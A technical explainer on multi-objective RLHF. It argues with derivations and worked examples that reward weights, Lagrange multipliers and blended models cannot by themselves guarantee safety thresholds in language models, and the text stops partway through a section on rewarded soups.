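# Why reward weights and Pareto-front steering cannot guarantee constraints in language models

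## What preference weights do and what a constraint demands

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model for several qualities at once, typically helpfulness (answering the request well) and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous or abusive content). These objectives conflict on some prompts. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about making a poison is also the most harmful one. Several methods therefore let the developer or user set how much weight each objective gets. This works well for qualities that people may reasonably trade against each other, but much less well for an objective that must never be given up, because someone who can increase the weight on safety can usually reduce it too.

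### Reward models and the KL penalty

Most of these methods start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score, to the picks. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

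P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change them, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Score differences are enough to rank responses but not to set a limit, because comparisons show that one response is worse than another without showing whether either is acceptable. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023) also collects a safe or unsafe label for each response, which sets a score of zero as the boundary between the two.

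The developer next adjusts the language model to earn high scores, and pays a charge for moving away from the reference model, the one that training starts from:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In this expression π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving them. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from, and without the charge the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible π has an exact form:

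π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, so ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If β is 1 and one response scores 5 points below another, training cuts its relative odds by a factor of about 150, but not to zero.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for r. This expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. Developers can then train the language model directly on the human picks as a classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The KL penalty remains, built into the loss.

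### Several rewards and one sum

With several objectives, each response gets a reward vector containing one score from each reward model. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that when one policy is ahead on one objective and behind on another, neither is best until somebody supplies a scalarization function, a rule for turning the vector into a single number. Linear scalarization is the common choice for language models. The developer picks non-negative preference weights w that sum to one and trains on w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … instead of the single reward r, with the KL penalty unchanged.

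The weights set how much a gain on one objective offsets a loss on another. Suppose response A scores 4 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, while response B scores 1 and 2. With both weights at 0.5, each response totals 1.5. If helpfulness is weighted 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, A leads by 2.0 to 1.4. Swapping those weights puts B ahead by 1.6 to 1.0. The weighted sum includes no minimum score for harmlessness, so the weights alone cannot guarantee that a response meets one.

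Such a dial can cover a wide range. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Their results include two runs of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. The runs' labels and scores indicate that each was trained on a single objective.

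| Model | Average helpfulness score | Share of harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness run | 9.52 | 38.88% |
| Safety run | −7.21 | 99.48% |

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable outcomes that no other attainable outcome dominates. A model on the front can still be unsafe. For example, a model that never refuses can be on the front if no other model matches its helpfulness while doing less harm.

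Researchers often compare whole fronts by hypervolume, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. For example, if three models score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference point is (0, 0), they dominate an area of 6. The measure rewards closeness to the front, spread and even spacing, but it does not account for limits on individual objectives. If harmlessness must be at least 2, the third model is unacceptable, yet removing it lowers the hypervolume from 6 to 5. A method can therefore improve its hypervolume by offering more settings that violate the constraint.

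Training a new model for every choice of weights is too expensive, so developers steer models after training. They can train one model per objective and blend the models' network parameters or outputs in proportions the user picks. They can also give the weights to a single model as input. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by putting them in front of the prompt. Or they can train a model to respond to requested scores, so that the user can ask for specific levels of helpfulness and harmlessness.

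### Four strengths of constraint

A constraint sets a limit, whereas a weighted sum lets gains on one objective offset losses on another at a set rate. Developers fit a cost model much as they fit a reward model, but to judgements of harm. The cost model scores each response, and the cost must stay at or below a threshold d. Methods differ in exactly which quantity they hold to that threshold.

| What must hold | In symbols | Example |
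|---|---|---|
| Average cost over many prompts stays below d | E[c] ≤ d | With d = 0, costs of −10 and 5 on two prompts average −2.5 and pass |
| Cost stays below d on each prompt | c(x, y) ≤ d for every x | The same two prompts fail, because of the 5 |
| Average cost stays below d with stated confidence | P( E[c] ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ | With d = 0, a test on fresh prompts puts average cost below −0.04 at 95% confidence |
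| The model never produces a forbidden response | P(forbidden response) = 0 | No prompt at all gets the model to reveal a stored password |

Safe RLHF and many of its successors constrain only the average cost of responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers relax the strict requirement because a neural network is hard to train when the cost of every possible response has to stay below zero. The strict and average versions are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues, for example, print Safe RLHF's constraint in the strict form, for every prompt and response, although the method enforces only the average.

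The costs of −10 and 5 come from Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, who call the problem "safety compensation": very safe responses pay for unsafe ones. They also show it in training. They began with a model whose average cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint left it prone to unsafe responses, while training against the violation on each prompt brought their number down. Figures from 2025 fit this picture. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a Safe RLHF run had a comfortably positive average harmlessness score of 1.83, and only 68.35% of its responses were harmless, slightly fewer than before the training. (They were promoting a rival method, so this may not be the best that Safe RLHF can do.)

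Much of the trouble comes from letting costs be negative, because a negative cost on one response can offset a violation on another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of constraint and assumes throughout that costs lie between 0 and 1. If a response has a cost of 1 when it breaks the rule and 0 when it does not, the average cost is the violation rate, and nothing can offset a violation. Peng and colleagues similarly replace every negative cost with zero. If the average is then zero, no response can have a cost above zero, so the average constraint is as strict as the one on each response.

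That equivalence holds only when the threshold is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "left", which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right", which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If damage must average at most 5, the best policy the paper describes goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, and about a third of episodes exceed 5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a well-chosen average constraint can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, but is not equivalent to one.

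A constraint on each prompt is also ambiguous, because it might limit either the average over the model's possible responses to that prompt or every one of those responses. Peng and colleagues take the stricter reading, but only for the prompts in their dataset, so their definition doesn't cover other prompts.

Statistical confidence strengthens the evidence that a model meets a constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) split their data in two. They train a candidate model on one part under a pessimistic cost limit, then use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is too high, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The amount of test data can determine whether a model passes. For example, if the limit is zero, the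 measured average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 3, the 95% upper bound is about −0.04 with 1,000 test prompts, so the model passes. With 400 prompts, the bound is about +0.05 and the same model fails.

This improves on Safe RLHF, which offers no such assurance. But the guarantee, at 95% confidence, still covers only an average. The costs of −10 and 5 could also pass this test, given enough prompts like them. The guarantee also applies only to a learned cost model's scores on prompts from the same source as the test data. Chittepu and colleagues fit that cost model to comparisons alone, which does not determine where zero lies on the cost scale. Other successors change the constraint itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions one that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the mean.

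The last row of the table is what people usually mean by "never", and it is the hardest to reach with rewards. The exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by positive factors, so any response that model could produce remains possible under any finite reward. Testing cannot establish that the violation rate is zero either. If 3,000 sampled responses contain no violation, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A developer who needs a rate of zero has to block violations by other means, such as an output filter, which must itself be free of errors.

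### Strict priority

A developer could also rank the objectives and allow no trade-offs between them. Under this strict priority (lexicographic ordering), the developer finds the policies that do best on the first objective, then chooses among them by the second. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such an ordering from an axiom called "Safety First", under which a gamble with any chance of the critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble with no such chance. The resulting ordering ranks policies by their probability of staying safe and uses the quality of the safe outcomes only to break ties.

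A threshold also takes precedence over the ordinary objectives. Roijers and colleagues note that any policy that fails a constraint ranks below any policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. But once a policy meets the threshold d, reducing violations further doesn't improve its ranking. Suppose the violation rate must not exceed 0.5%, and one model has a rate of 0.10% and a helpfulness of 9, while another has a rate of 0.09% and a helpfulness of 2. Both meet the threshold, so the more helpful model ranks higher. Giving strict priority to fewer violations would favor the other model, losing seven points of helpfulness to prevent one violation in ten thousand responses.

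Constraints and strict priority also differ when no policy meets the safety threshold. The constrained problem then has no solution, whereas strict priority still selects the safest available policy. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) count this as an advantage of strict priority in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, because the developer need not know beforehand how much safety is attainable. Their algorithms allow a small tolerance on the first objective, so in practice they behave much like a constraint with its threshold just short of the best attainable value. If zero risk is attainable, a threshold of zero and strict priority can select the same policy, as Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate with a path that must go around an unsafe area.

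Giving safety strict priority would probably make a language model much less helpful. Li and colleagues' safety run roughly shows the effect of pursuing only the first objective, and its helpfulness fell almost ten points below that of the model it started from. Exact ties in measured safety are rare, so the second objective would seldom affect the outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict the approach to objectives that cannot be traded off, and concede that these may be uncommon in practice.

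### Some setting, or every setting

A steerable model's behaviour depends on its setting, which may consist of preference weights, a mixing coefficient or requested scores. The model may therefore satisfy a constraint at some settings and violate it at others. The safe region is the set of settings at which the constraint holds. Asking whether the model satisfies the constraint can then mean asking whether the safe region contains any setting or whether it contains every available setting.

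Suppose that at most 5% of responses may be harmful. Of the two runs by Li and colleagues, the safety run meets this limit, with 0.52% harmful responses, and the helpfulness run fails, with 61.12%. A weight that steers between these two models therefore has some settings that meet the limit and others that far exceed it. If the constraint instead requires a forbidden response to have probability zero, and the reference model can produce that response, then no finite weights under a KL penalty satisfy it.

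A developer who picks one setting of the preference weights, tests it and locks it needs only at least one safe setting to exist. If users can change the weights themselves, every setting they can reach has to be safe.

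## Why a weighted sum of rewards does not hold a threshold

Putting a large weight on safety does not guarantee that harm stays below a limit, because the weight fixes only how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm. The exact solution for ideal training under a KL penalty gives the trained model's rate of harmful responses at each setting. For a given weight, that rate depends on the prompt, the responses the reference model can produce and β.

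### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt, and write R(y) for the weighted sum of rewards that response y earns, w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + …. Training chooses the probabilities π(y) to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since R(y) equals β log exp( R(y)/β ), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves a single sum:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) ] )

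The terms in square brackets do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a distribution π_w, and the objective becomes:

β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π_w ), where π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

Z does not depend on the policy π (the model's response probabilities), so training can only affect the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_w is the only optimal policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves uniqueness with the same rearrangement.

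The formula is easiest to read as odds. For two responses a and b:

π_w(a) / π_w(b) = ( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

The formula does not include the threshold d. Weighted reward affects the odds between two responses only through the gap in their rewards, and β sets the size of the effect. With β = 0.1, every 0.1 of extra reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7.

### One prompt at several weights

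Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous question in one of three ways, each with probability one third. It can refuse (helpfulness 0, harm 0), give a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details (helpfulness 0.6, harm 0), or give a full, harmful answer (helpfulness 1, harm 1). Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, so the reward is w · helpfulness − (1 − w) · harm. The reward is then 0 for the refusal, 0.6w for the partial answer and 2w − 1 for the harmful answer. The first four columns of the table use β = 0.1.

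| Weight on helpfulness | Refusal | Partial answer | Harmful answer | Harmful answer if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.002% | below 0.001% |
| 0.35 | 10.9% | 88.6% | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 90.9% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 54.5% | 44.6% | 40.1% |
| 1 | below 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Some responses are harmful even when all the weight is on harmlessness. The harmful share also rises unevenly with w. It grows about eightfold between w = 0.35 and w = 0.5, and reaches nearly half of all responses at w = 0.7.

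If the constraint allows at most 1% of responses to be harmful, the model meets it up to w ≈ 0.39, but this boundary changes with β. With β = 0.05, the model follows the rewards more closely and meets the constraint up to w ≈ 0.55. With β = 1, no weight satisfies the constraint, because even at w = 0 the KL penalty keeps the model close enough to its starting point that 15.5% of responses are harmful. A developer who tests a weight and then retrains with a different β has to test again.

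The boundary also depends on the prompt. Suppose that on another prompt the harmful answer has a helpfulness of 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the user needs the dangerous details. At w = 0.35 the weighted sum still ranks the harmful answer below the partial one, but the gap shrinks from 0.51 to 0.16. The odds of the harmful answer against the partial one rise from about 1 in 164 to about 1 in 5, and its share rises from 0.5% to 15%. With a helpfulness of 3, its share would be 86%. The weight on safety is the same in all three cases, but the harmful answer's higher helpfulness offsets more of its safety penalty.

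Averaging over prompts can hide a violation. If one prompt with a helpfulness of 2 appears among 99 ordinary ones, the average harmful share at w = 0.35 is only 0.7%. The model meets a 1% limit on average, even though the harmful share on that one prompt is fifteen times the limit.

### Moving the weight of another objective

Most steerable models have more than two objectives, and a user may want to change the weight on, say, detail or tone without touching safety. To see what that does to harm, let each weight vary on its own, without requiring the weights to sum to one. The logarithm of the optimum is:

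log π_w(y) = log π_ref(y) + Σ w_k r_k(y) / β − log Z

When w_k increases slightly, the middle term grows at the rate r_k(y)/β. The last term grows at the rate E[r_k]/β, where E is the average under the current model. So the log-probability of each response changes at the rate (r_k(y) − E[r_k])/β. Responses that score above the current average on objective k become more likely, and the others less. Multiplying by harm(y) · π_w(y) and adding up over responses gives the effect on average harm:

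∂E[harm] / ∂w_k = Cov( harm, r_k ) / β

Over many prompts, the covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. If harm is either 0 or 1, the covariance is positive when harmful responses score above the model's average on objective k, and extra weight on that objective then raises the harmful share.

For example, at w = 0.35 on the constructed prompt, helpfulness has a weight of 0.35 and harmlessness 0.65. Suppose the developer adds an objective for detail that scores the refusal 0, the partial answer 0.2 and the harmful answer 1. With no weight on detail, 0.5% of responses are harmful. A weight of 0.2 raises that share to 2.7%, which breaks a 1% limit even though the weight on harmlessness is still 0.65. The developer would have to add about 0.16 to that weight to bring the share back to 0.5%.

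A developer also cannot sort the other objectives into safe and risky ones in advance, because the covariance between an objective's reward and harmful answers depends on what the model currently does. Suppose a reward for warmth scores the refusal 0, the harmful answer 0.5 and the partial answer 1. If the model mostly refuses, the harmful answer scores above average, so more weight on warmth makes it more common. If the model mostly gives partial answers, the harmful answer scores below average, so the same change makes it rarer.

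The effect of the safety weight is more predictable. The safety reward is minus the harm, so the formula gives −Var(harm)/β, which is never positive. Raising the safety weight while the other weights are held fixed therefore cannot raise average harm. But when harm is either present or absent and has become rare, its variance is very small, so each further increase in the weight lowers the harmful share by less. When the weights must sum to one, raising the weight on detail also lowers another weight. If that is the safety weight, both changes can increase harm.

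### Weighted sums without a KL penalty

As β falls toward zero, the model increasingly favors the response with the highest weighted sum, and at β = 0 it always picks that response. In the constructed prompt, the partial answer and the harmful answer tie when 0.6w = 2w − 1, or w = 5/7 (about 0.71). As w rises past this value, the model switches from never giving the harmful answer to always giving it.

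Suppose the developer accepts harm in 1% of responses and wants as much helpfulness as that allows. The best policy gives partial answers 99% of the time and harmful ones 1% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.604. This policy maximizes the weighted sum only at w = 5/7, where it ties with every other mixture of the two answers, including always giving the harmful one. Any lower weight meets the constraint but gives up the extra 0.004 of helpfulness, which is a small loss in this example.

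Policies can mix the three responses in any proportion, so the average scores they can achieve on this prompt fill a triangle with the responses at its corners. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a broader version for Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. If there are finitely many states and actions, and all objectives share the same environment, the achievable averages form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes the weighted sum for some set of strictly positive weights.

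When every mixture of policies is available, linear scalarization can reach every part of the Pareto front, contrary to a common complaint. (The fronts that researchers measure with trained networks are sometimes non-convex, which the section on weight-conditioned policies covers.) But no choice of weights makes a point between two corners the only optimum, so maximizing the weighted sum does not ensure that an algorithm stops at the point where the constraint holds.

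The standard way to handle a constraint is to attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to it, a penalty per unit of violation, and the reward minus this penalty is again a weighted sum. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, use the term "the scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of finding the best value of λ, fixing it, and solving what remains as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. This can fail because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one may require the agent to choose at random.

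*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, gives an example with two states, left and right. On the right, the agent earns +1 on both the main reward and the constrained reward. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The constrained reward must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works out the case in which the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time. The starts on the right add 1/4 to the constrained average, which offsets moving right in a third of the starts on the left. The unique best policy therefore stays on the left with probability 2/3. If the constrained reward is instead multiplied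 by λ and added to the main reward, moving right from the left earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 it has no preference.

In the same example, the correct behaviour in one state depends on how often the agent starts in the other. If it started on the left only 60% of the time, it could move right in two thirds of those starts and still meet the constraint. Safety compensation in language models, where very safe responses offset unsafe ones, works the same way.

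Szepesvári compares the tie between policies to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice expects to break even whatever she does, so she can't work out how to play from his strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only the even mixture protects her. Similarly, many policies look equally good under the best multiplier, but only some of them satisfy the constraint.

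In both of these examples, setting the weight too cautiously still meets the constraint. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a problem in which caution doesn't help, because two constraints compete. An agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. The solution is to always choose between the two available moves with equal probability, which puts the agent in each place for exactly a third of the time.

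Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at base, λ₁ per step in R1 and λ₂ per step in R2.

| Weights on the regions | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to base whenever it can | Half its time at base, leaving too little for the two regions |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R1 for good | R2 goes unmonitored |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R2 for good | R1 goes unmonitored |
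| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

Equal weights above 1 don't help either, since they give an agent that has settled in one region no reason to visit the other. The correct policy is optimal only in the last row of the table, where every other policy is optimal too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that strong duality still holds, so the best multipliers give the correct value for the constrained problem. With both weights at 1, the total after subtracting the required shares is 1/3, which is the share of time the best policy spends at base. But the multipliers don't identify a policy that achieves this value. The paper's own algorithm keeps changing the weights while the agent acts, which the section on safe regions discusses.

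Moskovitz and colleagues note an exception for extreme thresholds. If the limit is close to the lowest or highest value any policy can reach, one reward dominates the sum, and a fixed weighting gives nearly the right policy. An example is a limit that holds harm close to its lowest attainable level. A fixed weighting is least reliable for limits in between, where the developer wants to allow some of a behaviour but not much.

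### What a KL penalty repairs

These failures come from ties, and a KL penalty removes ties. In the monitoring problem, suppose we penalize the agent for departing from a reference policy that chooses each option with equal probability. With both weights at 1, departing does not increase the weighted sum of rewards, so the agent copies the reference, which happens to be the correct policy. A different reference policy would require different weights.

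For language models this gives a real answer to the scalarization fallacy. Suppose the developer wants the most helpful model, after the KL penalty, whose average harm is at most d. For a given multiplier, the optimum has the familiar form:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (help − λ · harm) / β )

Average harm falls continuously as λ rises, at the rate Var(harm)/β given by the covariance formula. If the model already meets the limit d at λ = 0, it needs no penalty. Otherwise, as λ grows, average harm falls toward the lowest level that any mixture of the reference model's responses can reach. If d is above that level, some finite λ brings the average to exactly d. The requirement that some policy stay strictly below the limit is called Slater's condition. On the constructed prompt with β = 0.1, a λ of about 0.86 gives a harmful share of 1%.

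Several papers rely on this result. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that the KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so the constrained problem has exactly one optimal policy. It also shows that Slater's condition can be checked by finding one policy whose estimated safety reward exceeds the required minimum by more than the estimation error. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the closed form to replace a search over all policies with a search for the single number λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends strong duality to parameterized policies, provided that some policy in the parameterized family is strictly safe. Outside language models, Ding and colleagues get a unique solution by rewarding randomness and adding a small quadratic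 term in λ, but this slightly changes the problem being solved.

But the result only establishes that a suitable multiplier exists, and most multipliers are not suitable. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) states that maximizing the weighted sum solves the constrained problem when λ is optimal, but need not do so for an arbitrary fixed λ. The developer still has to find the optimal value, which the section on training to a threshold covers. If a user then moves the weights away from that value, the guarantee no longer applies.

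Weights that sum to one may not be able to express the right multiplier. Dividing the weighted objective by the helpfulness weight w gives a harm multiplier of (1 − w)/w and a KL coefficient of β/w. Reducing w therefore raises both the penalty on harm and the penalty on departing from the reference model, which is why no weight met the 1% limit at β = 1. With the KL coefficient held at 1 and the multiplier free to grow, a λ of about 4.6 meets the limit.

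The right multiplier also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose there are 99 ordinary prompts and one whose harmful answer has a helpfulness of 2, again with β = 0.1. The multiplier of 0.86, which was correct for the ordinary prompts alone, gives an average harmful share of about 2%. Raising it to 1.14 brings the average back to 0.99%, which satisfies the constraint. But the model then gives the harmful answer 93% of the time on the unusual prompt and almost never on the others, so one prompt accounts for nearly all of the permitted harm.

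No finite λ or finite reward can bring average harm down to a limit of zero. Harm cannot be negative, so no policy can have average harm strictly below zero, and Slater's condition fails.

All of this describes the exact optimum. A network trained only to near the optimum can produce more harm than the formula predicts, so a developer still has to measure the violation rate.

### Large penalties and strict priority

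If reasonable weights do not hold a threshold, a developer could try a penalty so large that no amount of helpfulness could make up for harm. Whether this gives avoiding harm strict priority depends on what the penalty has to achieve.

A weighted sum of rewards is a single number, which cannot fully describe preferences that put safety first. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes continuity, meaning that if one outcome is best, another is worst and a third lies in between, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the third. Shakerinava and colleagues show that their "Safety First" axiom breaks this assumption. Under the axiom, a gamble between the best safe outcome and the unsafe one is worse than the middling safe outcome at any risk above zero and better at zero risk, so the two are never equal. A theorem Hausner published in 1954 shows that when preferences satisfy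 the other standard axioms but not continuity, their utilities are lists of numbers, compared in order until two entries differ.

With any finite penalty, there is a level of risk at which a gamble and a safe choice have equal expected value. Suppose the unsafe outcome counts as −1,000, and an agent can either take a safe outcome worth 0.6 or gamble on one worth 1. The agent gambles whenever the risk of the unsafe outcome is below about 1 in 2,500. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that level to about 1 in 2.5 million, whereas an agent that gave safety strict priority would take the safe outcome at any nonzero risk.

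Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for reward functions that depend only on the current state and action. If one such reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal, that goal must be equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of its objectives. Strict priority is not equivalent to such a sum, and neither is a threshold, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. A threshold ranks policies only by safety when they violate the limit and only by the other objective when they meet it, while a weighted sum trades the two objectives at the same rate in both cases.

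Their result is about ranking every policy, but they also find that some reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They consider the full ranking more important because training rarely finds the true optimum in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. This reasoning applies to language models too.

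A large enough penalty on harm can select the same optimum as strict priority. A finite environment without a KL penalty has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap δ between the lowest attainable harm and the next lowest. If average helpfulness varies by at most B, any penalty above B/δ selects a policy that strict priority would also select. For example, if the safest policies never cause harm, the next safest cause it 0.1% of the time, and helpfulness varies by at most 1, a penalty just over 1,000 is enough. If the next safest policies cause harm once in a million episodes, the penalty has to exceed a million. The developer usually doesn't know δ, and it can be tiny.

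Ding and colleagues show that if some policy stays strictly below the limit, the best multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching to that policy, divided by the policy's margin below the limit. On the constructed prompt without a KL penalty, always giving the partial answer loses 0.004 of helpfulness and has a margin of 0.01, so the bound is 0.4. This equals the penalty at which the partial and harmful answers tie.

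With a KL penalty, a large harm penalty C can come very close to strict priority but cannot reach it. On the constructed prompt with β = 0.1 and C = 2, the model gives the harmful answer about once in nine million responses. As C goes to infinity, the model approaches the strict-priority solution, which gives probability only to harmless responses and favors the more helpful ones.

The closed form even gives a limit for each prompt, if helpfulness scores are confined to a range from 0 to B and harm is either 0 or 1. Let q be the share of harmful responses that the reference model gives to the prompt. After ideal training:

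odds of a harmful response ≤ ( q / (1 − q) ) · exp( (B − C) / β )

With B = 1, β = 0.1 and q = 1/3, a penalty of about 1.4 keeps the harmful share at or below 1% whatever the helpfulness scores are, and a penalty of about 2.3 keeps it below one in a million. Even if the reference model gives harmful responses 99.9% of the time, a penalty of about 2.2 is enough to meet the 1% limit. So a penalty can hold a threshold on individual prompts, but only under assumptions that are not part of the weighted sum.

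The most important assumption is the cap on helpfulness. Learned reward models often have no cap, and the average helpfulness scores of Li and colleagues' two single-objective runs were more than 16 points apart. Without a cap, a harmful response to some prompt can always score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh the penalty, as the harmful answer with a helpfulness of 2 began to do. The developer can impose a cap by clipping the scores, so that every score above B counts as B. The bound also fails on prompts to which the reference model has no harmless response, and the penalty has no effect on harmful responses that the harm score misses.

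A large penalty also causes problems when harm scores are graded. If a learned model scores two harmless responses at 0.01 and 0.03, a penalty of 100 lowers the second response's reward by 2 points more than the first's. That is twice the whole range of helpfulness, so the penalized model would choose between them based on a difference that may be noise. A large penalty works best when the harm score is zero for every acceptable response.

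For a steerable model, the cap must hold at every setting. If users can raise the weight on helpfulness without limit, the maximum reward for a harmful response also rises and eventually exceeds C. But if users can only divide a total weight of one among objectives scored between 0 and 1, and cannot change the penalty on harm, no response can get more than 1 from those objectives. A fixed penalty of 1.4 would then keep an ideally trained model within the 1% limit on each prompt at every setting, provided that β = 0.1 and q is no higher than 1/3.

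## Blending the parameters or outputs of separately trained models

A developer can train one model per objective and blend the models' parameters or output probabilities in proportions the user picks, which avoids retraining for every choice of preference weights. Like preference weights, these mixing coefficients set no threshold that the blended model must meet. A blend can also be less safe than any of the models in it.

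### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, blend parameters in three steps:

1. Start from one pre-trained, instruction-tuned model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters number by number, θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, with mixing coefficients that are non-negative and sum to one.
3. Try several sets of coefficients on validation prompts and keep the set that scores best on the user's own reward.

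Blending parameters produces one network of the usual size, so running it takes no more compute than running a single model. Two training runs are enough to produce a continuous range of blends between two objectives, whereas training on weighted rewards requires a separate run for each blend.

The success of parameter blending is surprising because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so a network halfway between two good ones may be bad. Rame and colleagues attribute this success to the shared starting point, which keeps the fine-tuned copies close together, and cite earlier work in which blending failed for networks trained from scratch. When the copies are close enough, averaging their parameters gives nearly the same output as running both and averaging their predictions.

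The method rests on two assumptions, which the paper calls working hypotheses. One is linear mode connectivity. Write R_k(θ) for the average score on reward k of the model with parameters θ. Then for every reward and every choice of coefficients:

R_k( a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … ) ≥ a₁R_k(θ₁) + a₂R_k(θ₂) + …

For example, if two models average 2 and 6 on some reward, their equal blend must average at least 4. The other assumption is that the blends cover the whole Pareto front that fine-tuning could reach. For any preference weights, some blend would then maximize the weighted sum of rewards, though its mixing coefficients may differ from those weights.

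### What is proved and what is observed

The proofs assume that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, with its peak at the model trained on that reward. This approximation is reasonable when the models are close together. A quadratic function with a peak is concave, so linear mode connectivity follows immediately.

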